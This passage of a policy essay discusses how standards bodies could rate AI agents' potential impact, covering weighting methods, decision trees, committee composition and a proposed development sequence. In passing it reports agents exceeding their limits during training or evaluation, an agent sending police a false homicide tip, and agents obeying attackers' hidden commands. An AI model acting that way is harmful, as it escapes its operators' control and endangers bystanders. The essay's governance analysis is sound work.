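Climate change counted about twice as much as cancer before the adjustment and about ten times as much after it, although nobody had said that cancer mattered less. The adjustment reasonably aims to stop shaky figures from dominating a total, but it also gives less weight to harms that scientists know less about. Agent assessors should not copy this step, because the worst things an agent could do are often the ones with the least data, and they would nearly disappear from the score. An assessor can report the strength of the evidence separately, as Naik and colleagues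 do when they grade agents' code.

ISO 14044, the international standard for life-cycle assessment, restricts weighting. It treats weights as value choices, on which people and organisations may reasonably differ. A shoe company may use weights internally to choose between two designs, but not in a study meant to support a public claim that its shoe is better for the environment than a competitor's. Where weighting is allowed, the standard calls for keeping the unweighted results available and suggests trying several sets of weights.

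One objection to ISO's rule is that readers will apply weights anyway. A shopper faced with 16 results may look only at climate change, which gives it a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. The EU, unlike ISO, made weighting a standard step in its method. ISO's rule still addresses a real risk, because a company that can choose its own weights can usually find some that make its product rank first.

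The same would be true of a vendor that advertised its agent as having less potential impact than a rival's. A rule like ISO's would let the vendor use a weighted score to decide which of its own products to test first, but would require it to publish the separate ratings when comparing its agent with competitors' agents.

### Swing weighting

A group that decides to set weights has to ask its members the right question. "How important is reversibility?" is a poor one, because reversibility hardly affects a ranking if every agent under review can undo its actions within an hour or two. Swing weighting deals with this by asking about a specific change, or swing, on each dimension. For reversibility and scale, it could work as follows:

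1. Fix the ends of each dimension. Reversibility runs from "staff can restore everything within an hour" (0) to "nobody can restore anything" (1). Scale runs from 10 people affected (0) to 10,000 (1).
2. Imagine a deployment at 0 on both. Ask the assessor which swing from 0 to 1 would add more to its potential, and give that swing 100 points. Suppose a hospital's assessor chooses reversibility.
3. Ask how big the other swing is by comparison. The assessor gives scale 60 points.
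4. Divide by the total. Reversibility gets 100/160 = 0.625 and scale gets 60/160 = 0.375.
5. Place each real deployment on both dimensions, multiply by the weights and add.

Now suppose a retailer's assessor gives the opposite answers, with 100 points for scale and 60 for reversibility. They both rate an agent that edits a clinic's records and one that sets a shop's prices:

| | Reversibility | Scale | Hospital's weights | Retailer's weights |
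|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| Pricing agent | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.675 |

The hospital ranks the records agent higher and the retailer ranks the pricing agent higher. Swing weighting has no built-in way to settle this. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 0.5 for each dimension, which puts the pricing agent ahead by 0.6 to 0.5 and overrules the hospital's ranking without anyone having answered its argument. It would be better to report that the order changes when reversibility's weight passes 0.583. The two assessors could then discuss whether the weight should be above or below it.

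The weights are valid only for the ranges in the first step. If the group later extends the scale from 10,000 people to 10 million, the swing becomes much bigger and everyone has to answer again.

Adding the weighted ratings also assumes that the dimensions don't affect each other's importance, but reversibility and scale probably do. Going from 10 people to 10,000 matters far more if nobody can undo the damage than if staff can fix it in an hour. An assessor can check for this by asking for the scale swing twice, once with the most reversible rating and once with the least. If the answers differ a lot, comparing whole combinations of ratings, as the CVSS experts did, would be better.

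### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is a way for a group to revise its estimates without a meeting in which the most senior or most talkative person wins. It can be combined with swing weighting:

1. A facilitator chooses a panel and sends everyone the same question.
2. Each member answers privately and gives reasons.
3. The facilitator returns a summary with the median, the spread and the reasons, but no names.
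4. Members answer again and may change their minds.
5. The rounds stop at a limit fixed in advance, or once the answers have stopped moving.

Delphi is most useful when panel members know different things. Suppose a panel estimates what share of an adviser's bad recommendations clients reject, and the first answers range from 10% to 90%. One member has seen a bank's logs, in which clients rejected about 20%. Once the others read this, their answers should move closer together because they now share that evidence.

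If members still disagree about values after the last round, the panel should report the disagreement. If half the members say that one overdose is as bad as losing $10,000 and half say $1 million, the midpoint of $505,000 represents nobody's view. The facilitator should publish both figures with the reasons for them, and a sensitivity analysis can show whether the difference affects any ranking. Apparent agreement also needs checking, because members may move towards the median out of tiredness, or those who disagree may drop out.

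Other methods hide persistent disagreement more thoroughly. Mell combines experts' comparisons by replacing each pair of opposite votes with one vote for "equal". If six experts say that A is far worse than B and six say the reverse, this produces six votes for a tie, though none of the experts believes A and B are equal. Elo would also put A and B close together. These results are acceptable when experts are making random errors about a close call, but misleading when they seriously disagree.

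### Thresholds and decision trees

A minimum threshold triggers a duty whenever an agent reaches a certain level on one dimension, whatever its other ratings. For example, a regulator could require outside testing of any agent that could kill somebody before a person can step in. This requirement would apply even if the agent's other effects were inexpensive or reversible. The MLCommons ladder applies the same idea to an agent's quality, using a sequence of thresholds.

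People who disagree about weights can still agree on a threshold. Those who give rights infinite weight and those who give them a large but finite weight may both accept a rule that humans must review any agent able to deny benefits. Setting the threshold still requires judgement, and it gives people an incentive to stay just below it. If extra duties began at refunds of $200, many shops would cap their agents' refunds at $199.

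A decision tree combines several thresholds into one procedure. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2019, replaces a security score with a recommended action. Koscinski and colleagues describe the version that CISA uses. An assessor answers four questions:

- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw, or is there a public demonstration of how to?
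- Would an attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Is the effect on the organisation's mission and on public well-being low, medium or high?

Each of the 36 possible sets of answers leads to one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner than usual, and "Act" means involving leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

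CISA answers the last question with a small table that has no numbers. The answer is "high" if a flaw has any irreversible effect on public well-being, even if it barely affects the organisation's own mission, or if it affects an essential mission, even if the public would hardly notice. The table contains a value judgement, but anybody can read and dispute it without knowing algebra.

The judgement can greatly change the results. When Koscinski and colleagues set mission and well-being to medium for all 600 Microsoft flaws, only 58 fell into the top three categories, but more than half did when they set it to high. An organisation that rated everything essential would lose most of the benefit of sorting.

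A tree for agents would drop the question about current attacks, since it concerns likelihood. It could be as short as this:

1. Could the agent cause death or permanent injury before a person can stop it? If so, require outside testing and a named person on duty.
2. If not, is its response margin negative? If people have time to step in, normal checks are enough.
3. If the margin is negative, could it cause more than $100,000 of losses before someone stops it? If so, require a lower limit or a delay. If not, require a monthly review.

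The medicine and refund agents can both be assessed without converting an overdose into dollars. The medicine agent gets the strictest outcome at the first question. The refund agent passes with normal checks while the bank holds refunds for six hours. After the switch to instant refunds, its margin is negative and it could lose $120,000, so the shop has to restore a delay or lower the limit.

Trees can also replace an existing score. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which maintains SSVC, has turned the groupings behind CVSS 4.0 into decision tables. These give a rating such as "high" without a numerical score, as CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* explains. A tree is easier to correct than a formula, because changing one branch doesn't affect the others. But everything on a branch gets the same outcome, so if a regulator has 50 agents marked for outside testing and enough staff for ten, the tree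 can't help it choose which ten to test.

### Profiles and sector-specific weights

An impact profile leaves the weighting to its readers. A hospital can look first at reversibility and an insurer at the largest possible loss, using the same published figures. Choosing which dimensions to include and how to order them still involves value judgements, but readers can see which dimensions were included and ask for others.

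Sectors that want their own scores can each apply their own weights to a common profile. Researchers have taken a similar approach with disability weights. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) produced a national set from 3,994 respondents. *Can global or national disability weights represent provincial level?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) works on a set for a single Chinese province and treats it as an open question whether universal weights are desirable. Local weights may fit local opinion better, but they make totals hard to compare. If the burden of deafness is higher on one side of a border, that could reflect more deaf people or just a higher weight.

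Publishing the unweighted figures limits this problem, because a regulator can recalculate a bank's score with a hospital's weights. Similarly, CVSS users can adjust the score for their own systems, and FIRST lets industries such as car making add their own measures if they keep the official ones. Some other measures, including safety and ease of recovery, appear beside the score without affecting it, so CVSS, the best-known single score in security, also provides a partial profile.

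### When to use a score and when to use a profile

The best argument for a single score is that people who receive a profile will combine the ratings in their heads. They may weight the ratings differently from one day to the next, or give more weight to those that favour a vendor they already like. A published formula applies the same weights to every agent, and critics can examine them. A single score also allows simple rules, such as requiring a director's approval for any agent that scores above 7, and lets a company with thousands of agents sort them automatically.

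The best argument for profiles is that a score can hide what kind of harm an agent could do. An agent that could kill one patient and an agent that could annoy a million customers might both score 6, even though they need completely different precautions. A score also makes a committee's value judgements look like measurements. Stenberg reports that some companies have contracts requiring them to deal with security alerts within a set number of days. A score that an official chose in a hurry can therefore create a legal duty for someone who doesn't know how it was chosen.

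Scores suit an organisation's frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which of its agents to inspect first, if it has chosen its own weights and can correct mistakes. An insurer also needs a single number, the premium, but should calculate it from possible losses and their likelihood instead of reusing a general rating of potential.

Profiles are better for public comparisons between competitors, for licensing, and for any decision that could expose people to serious harm without their consent. A regulator deciding whether to allow the medicine agent needs to know that nurses would arrive three minutes too late, and would learn little from whether the agent scores 7 or 8.

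Procurement needs both thresholds and weights. A buyer with 40 bids could use thresholds to reject any agent that could do something unacceptable, then score the rest with weights it published before seeing the bids. EU law generally requires public buyers to announce the relative weights of their criteria in advance. Publishing the weights first stops a buyer from adjusting them until a favourite wins, though a vendor could still design its product around them.

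Anyone who publishes a score should also publish the ratings behind it. As a condition of using CVSS, FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector, which records the ratings. A hospital that disagrees with the weights can then replace them and keep the ratings.

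## What the collaborative process needs

A hospital can replace a committee's weights with its own only if every assessor has used the same rules to produce the ratings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want industry practitioners, safety researchers and governance bodies to develop such rules together. These groups know different things and stand to gain or lose from different results, so the ratings will depend partly on who takes part and how they make decisions.

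### Consensus without unanimity

A standard requires consensus, though not unanimity. ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition to substantial issues from any important part of the concerned interests. The process must also consider all parties' views and try to reconcile conflicting arguments.

Suppose a committee wants assessors to calculate an agent's response margin from average staff response times. If a vendor dislikes the wording but drops its objection after a discussion, the committee has consensus. The committee doesn't have consensus if hospitals keep objecting that nurses take much longer to respond at night, even if vendors outnumber the hospitals ten to one.

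Many standards bodies also vote. ISO approves a draft International Standard if at least two-thirds of the votes from a committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, a draft with 21 votes in favour and nine against would meet the first condition, at 70%, but fail the second because 30% of the votes are against it.

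The definition doesn't specify who counts as an important part of the concerned interests. Patients who have no seat on a committee can't sustain opposition, so the committee could reach consensus on how to rate AI agents used in medicine without hearing from them.

Consensus on weights will be harder to reach than consensus on rating rules. Someone who believes that no saving can make up for wrongly denying a person benefits has no reason to accept a formula that trades one for the other. The same person might readily agree on how to count wrongful denials.

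### What each group supplies

Practitioners have most of the deployment data. A bank knows how long it holds each payment and how often its staff reject an agent's proposals, while outsiders could only guess. NIST's AI centre sought this kind of evidence in early 2026, when it asked developers and deployers for examples of agents in use and of how they had managed the risks, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*.

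If a high rating brings extra duties, vendors have a reason to argue for rules that produce low ratings. Their customers' interests are more mixed. A hospital that would have to compensate injured patients wants to know how an agent could harm them, but it might also prefer a low official rating if a high one meant hiring another nurse.

Insurers would lose money by underestimating an agent's impact potential, but they also sell more insurance when agents seem dangerous. They already take part in writing standards. Huang announced that OWASP had released version 0.8 of its scoring system jointly with AIUC-1, a standard for agents from a company that also arranges insurance for them.

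Safety researchers supply test methods and pay attention to rare, severe outcomes. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor explains that older tests of a flight-booking agent checked only whether the final booking was correct, so an agent could pass after making a huge mistake along the way. Researchers have interests too, since alarming results can attract funding and attention. Some also depend on AI companies, which can limit outside evaluators' access or stop working with them.

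Governance bodies supply a legal purpose and the authority to act on a rating. A regulator can say whether a high rating will require a licence or just an extra inspection, and therefore how accurate the rating has to be. Regulators also want rules they can defend in court and apply with the staff they have.

They may not have many. NIST's centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. (US agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, since September 2026.) In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI had no permanent head and that officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. It had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, though it still issues guidance.

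The 2025 footnote leaves out the people whom agents affect, although the paper's abstract mentions members of the public. Affected people often know things about the consequences that the other groups don't. A bank may record a frozen account as a two-day delay without knowing that it made the customer miss the rent. Some affected people never chose to deal with an agent. One agent recently sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which could have harmed anyone it implicated.

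Official guidance on agents has a similar gap. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October 2026 by NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents under training or evaluation exceed their limits. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Under the guidance, developers should coordinate with affected parties, but it is written mainly for the organisations that train or evaluate agents. Someone whose computers an agent had attacked would have to rely on those organisations to follow voluntary advice.

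Affected people wouldn't always want higher ratings. A patient in pain at night might prefer a medicine agent that responds in one minute over a nurse who takes 20, and would be worse off if an excessive rating kept the agent off the ward.

### Who sits on the committees

Companies far outnumber civil society on CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the main European AI standards committee, which writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards and searched social media and public documents for *Bias baked in* (2025). Of the 143 committee members it identified, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society, according to *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*.

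These figures come from a sample the group assembled itself, without an official list of participants. Consultants may be keener than civil servants to advertise their committee work online, which would make the corporate share look too high.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, gives a similar account as a participant. It joined the committee's work through the British standards body in March 2026. Its *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) describes meetings attended overwhelmingly by company representatives, because few public-interest organisations can spare the time and technical staff. Those that take part can affect the technical content. WITNESS, for example, has proposed definitions and evaluation methods for watermarks, which mark images and video as AI-generated.

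National standards bodies cast the final votes, so the mix of individual experts matters most during drafting, when the experts choose the definitions. If they defined "control" in a way that gave trading agents low ratings, a national body could object when it votes, but that would be late in the process.

Other venues also attract mostly technical people. McGregor and colleagues, the 39 people who wrote the MLCommons maturity ladder, include academics and staff of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Qualcomm. None lists a consumer group, a patients' organisation or a trade union as an affiliation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, NIST's AI Consortium began with more than 280 organisations in 2023 and is now admitting others with technical expertise on a first-come, first-served basis. The expertise requirement would make it hard for a patients'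 group with no engineers to join.

One-off events are easier to join. More than 400 people from government, industry, academia, standards organisations and civil society took part in a NIST workshop on AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. But speaking once at a workshop gives a person much less influence than editing a draft for two years.

### Where the work could happen

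At least six existing venues could take on some of the work.

| Venue | Who takes part | What it produces | How it decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | US agencies, companies, researchers and the public | Voluntary guidelines and research | The agency decides after public comment | Running since February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies, including those of the US and China | International AI standards | Consensus, then a vote by national bodies | Published its impact-assessment standard, ISO/IEC 42005, in 2025 |
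| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies and their experts | European standards for the AI Act | Consensus, then a vote in which larger countries count for more | One harmonised standard published, others due by early 2027 |
| MLCommons | Companies, academics and individual experts | Benchmarks and draft profiles | Agreement in working groups | Prototype ladder and drafts on finance and privacy |
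| OWASP's scoring project | Volunteer security specialists | A severity score for flaws in agents | Project leaders decide after comments | Version 0.8, a draft |
| China's industry ministry committee | Companies, research institutes and government bodies | National and industry standards | The government approves drafts | Set up in December 2024 |

None of the first five is developing a common measure of causal impact potential. China spreads its AI standards work over several bodies, so a comparable scale could exist there without assessors elsewhere knowing about it.

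ISO/IEC 42005 guides an organisation through assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, including when to do the assessment, whom to involve and what to record. But it sets no common scale, so two organisations' results may not be comparable.

The MLCommons draft on agents in finance comes closer because its profiles record each agent's permitted actions and limits, but it covers only one sector.

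In October 2026, NIST published ten principles for identifying and authorising AI agents. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, minimal and temporary access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter (Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). A company that followed them could tell an assessor what each agent can access, which many companies currently can't.

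In November, NIST requested comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much access to an AI system adds to what people can do, such as how much further an attacker gets with a model's help. Measuring uplift and rating causal impact both require a comparison with what would have happened without the AI. But uplift concerns people who use AI as an aid, whereas a refund agent acts without anyone asking it for help.

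The October guidance on incidents also calls for severity scoring, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Severity scores could provide evidence about past damage, but the guidance defines incidents too narrowly for an impact rating. It counts only actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, and it treats an attacker's hidden command as an instruction. This makes sense for finding agents that depart from their instructions by themselves. An impact rating also has to include agents that obey an attacker, because a bank loses the same amount from a transfer whether an attacker prompted it or the agent acted on its own.

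No single venue could develop the standard alone. MLCommons can build and run tests but has no legal authority, while SC 42 has international standing but doesn't run agents in test environments. NIST offers a way to connect them, because a task group in its consortium writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it submits to bodies outside government. A group could write and test the rating rules as a zero draft, then submit the result to SC 42.

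### Delays in Europe

In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act, with a deadline of April 2025. The first came out in July 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports in its November roundup that the Commission had published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it is now legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements for quality management. WITNESS expects the other standards by early 2027, almost two years after the original deadline.

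Lawmakers then had to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk systems, partly to allow time for standards (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The rules for uses such as hiring and border control moved by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI safety components in products moved by a year, to August 2028.

The first standard covers how a company manages quality, which is probably easier to agree on than what its systems can do. A committee can require a vendor to keep records of its tests without deciding how many injuries are as serious as a million-dollar loss. A standard for causal impact would have to describe the agents themselves, so it could take longer.

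European standards take an average of six years to develop. In October 2026, the Commission proposed changes that it says would cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The changes include clearer deadlines and the use of interim results. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. Even four years is a long time for agents. Work on a standard published today would have begun around the time ChatGPT came out, when few people were using language models to operate other software.

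### Confidentiality and funding

Companies don't want to show competitors how their agents work, and a public list of every account an agent can reach would help thieves. But outsiders can't judge a committee's work if they don't know who took part or what its members discussed.

To protect company secrets, evaluators have tried publishing results while keeping some details private. The governments in the joint testing exercise reported how two models performed without naming them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST programme that instead grades models on data it keeps private, so developers can't train their models on the answers. McGregor and colleagues likewise plan to share only some information about their benchmarks and to replace the data periodically.

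An impact rating could combine the two methods. The assessor would see the bank's full list of accounts and limits, while the public profile would include only the largest possible loss and how long staff have to stop it. A second assessor should also see the full list, because otherwise nobody could check the public figure.

Committee secrecy has been harder to reduce. When Corporate Europe Observatory complained about missing minutes and participant lists, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cited a mandatory code of conduct that includes transparency. Chairs remind participants of the code at the start of each meeting, but this is a weak remedy because reminding participants does not let outsiders know who they are.

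The campaign group then took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The complaint also alleged unbalanced representation, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. After the inquiry, the Ombudsman asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A committee on agents could avoid such a dispute by publishing its members' names and employers, along with its minutes, from the first meeting.

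Publishing minutes doesn't help a charity that can't afford to send anyone to meetings. EU law allows the Commission to fund European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests in standards work. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness, regularly summarises AI standards work in Europe and elsewhere. It helps small organisations decide which meetings matter, but they still need money to attend.

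Full balance would be expensive. To keep the 79 people from business but reduce their share to a third, the committee would need 237 members, which means adding 94 from other backgrounds. It would be cheaper to give each group an equal share of the seats on the small team that edits the drafts, and to pay members whose employers don't pay them for this work.

### Conflicts of interest and national rivalry

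Nearly everyone who knows enough to rate agents has some stake in the result, so excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would exclude most of the expertise. A committee can instead limit how much power any one interest has. ANSI, which accredits standards developers in the US, has traditionally tested for balance by checking that no single interest category makes up more than a third of a body that writes safety standards, or a majority of a body that writes other standards.

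Companies and consultancies make up 55% of the European sample, which would fail both tests if they all counted as one category. They might not be counted that way, because ANSI's categories usually separate producers from users. A committee on agents should make the same distinction, since a hospital that buys an agent and the vendor that sells it want different things. The committee should also ask consultants to name their clients.

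Conflicts of interest can also arise among the people who organise the process. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports on a complaint that consultancies helping the Commission with its code of practice for general-purpose AI had such conflicts. People who summarise comments or pick reference cases can influence a result without voting, so disclosure rules should cover support staff too.

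The US might leave more of the work to industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the government may let AI company leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body would have good access to deployment data and could probably act faster than an international committee. But the companies would write the rules that determine their own duties, so outsiders would have good reason to distrust a low rating unless independent assessors could reproduce it.

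Countries compete over standards as well. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among the initiative's aims. Even a technical choice can favour one country's firms. For example, a country that mainly exports robots would prefer a lower weight on physical environments than a country that mainly exports software agents.

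Rivals have still worked together on AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. All contributed as individuals, so nobody had to negotiate an official position first. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving them no more access than they need and making sure people can interrupt them.

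That cooperation was easier because each side gives up little by sharing a research agenda, as Casper and Mindermann acknowledge. A country would lose much more from a rating that kept its products out of foreign hospitals. Experts from rival countries could therefore start by rating the same fictional deployments, since those ratings would have no consequences for any company.

### A possible sequence

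A committee could develop the assessment in seven steps, doing the parts that need least agreement on values first.

1. **Agree on the purpose and the unit.** The purpose might be to decide which deployments need outside testing. The unit would then be one deployment, with its model, tools, permissions and limits fixed on a stated date.
2. **Draft the rating rules.** A small, balanced group writes a rule for each dimension, with examples of borderline cases, and asks for comments. It publishes a reply to each substantial objection.
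3. **Rate shared reference cases blind.** Assessors from all four groups rate the same 20 or so deployments, without seeing vendors' names or one another's ratings. The cases should include awkward ones, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, a payment agent and a chatbot with millions of users.
4. **Publish the disagreements.** The committee reports them by dimension and by group, together with the reasons. It rewrites any rule that assessors read in different ways and tests it on new cases.
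5. **Settle the weights or decline to set any.** The committee first checks whether plausible weights change the order of the reference cases. If they do, and members still disagree after seeing the same evidence, it publishes profiles without a total.
6. **Pilot the assessment in two sectors.** Hospitals and payment firms would be a good pair, because they differ in how easily they can undo mistakes.
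7. **Number each version and revise it.** Every rating states which version produced it. Assessors rate the reference cases again under each new version, so that readers can see how much of a change comes from the rules.

The first two steps needn't take years. NIST published its concept paper on agents' identities in February 2026, received more than 600 responses and released its ten principles in October. Biometric Update reports that the responses directly shaped the principles. Rating rules are harder to write than principles, but eight months still seems realistic for a first draft and comments.

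Blind rating can show whether one group tends to give lower ratings than another. Suppose vendors' staff and hospital staff each agree on one rating per case for 20 cases. The groups match on ten cases, and the vendors' rating is lower on nine of the other ten. If neither group tended to rate lower, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 2% of the time (22/1,024). The test assumes that the cases are independent. It uses only the direction of each difference, so it works with an ordinal scale.

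A consistent difference could mean that the vendors are protecting their products or that they know about safeguards the hospital staff missed. To investigate, the committee could give a vendor's staff the same description of a fictional agent, telling some that it is their own firm's product and others that it is a competitor's. If those who thought it was their own firm's gave lower ratings, self-interest would be the likely cause. If both groups gave the same ratings, the committee should look for a difference in knowledge or an ambiguous rule.

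In the pilot, hospital assessors should also rate some of the payment firms' agents, and the payment firms' assessors some of the hospitals', to check that the rules work for people who don't know the sector, as common rules must. Each sector should record how long an assessment takes, because a small clinic may be unable to afford one that needs three specialists for a week. The pilot should also deliberately change a few permissions to test the assessment's validity.

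Affected people take part in most of these steps. They can suggest outcomes that the draft has left out, comment on the reference cases and answer surveys about how serious each outcome would be. Estimating what an agent could do with a database login is the specialists' job.

### Whether to start now

A serious objection is that an early standard could lock in a poor measure. If regulators had adopted the efficacy matrix in 2025 and imposed heavy duties on agents rated E.3 or higher, makers of robot vacuum cleaners would now be paying for safety reviews. Some vendors would have designed their payment agents to count as "simulated". Companies that had paid to comply would then have a reason to resist a better rule.

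Even voluntary guidance can become hard to change. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's agent initiative could lead to guidance that influences procurement requirements, vendor checks and possibly supervision in regulated sectors. If many contracts require a rating below 4, changing what a 4 means could put companies in breach.

But waiting would not keep poor measures out of use, because companies and private groups are already writing their own. McGregor and colleagues argue that different benchmarks and metrics make products nearly impossible to compare and can leave hazards undetected until after release. Converting between scales also takes more work as their number grows. Eight private scales would need 28 conversion tables, one for each pair, but only eight tables if agents were described in a shared format. Many of the 28 would be impossible to write, since ratings from a scale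 that omits reversibility can't be converted to a scale that includes it.

Private scales can become permanent too. If most insurers adopted one company's questionnaire, vendors would design their products around it, possibly before patients and regulators had a chance to object. The company could also charge for using the questionnaire or keep its formula secret.

The risk of locking in a bad measure comes mostly from attaching legal duties to it before anyone has tested it. The EU set dates for its high-risk rules before the supporting standards existed and then had to postpone those dates. A committee could publish rating rules for trial use and ask regulators to attach no duties to them until the two pilots have finished. In the meantime, regulators could still use simple thresholds for the worst cases.

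ISO publishes Technical Specifications for subjects that are still developing, and reviews them within three years, compared with five for a full International Standard. Three years is still slow for agents, so the committee should review its rules at least once a year and give each version an expiry date. If assessors still couldn't agree on a dimension by that date, the rule for it would lapse unless the committee decided to keep it.
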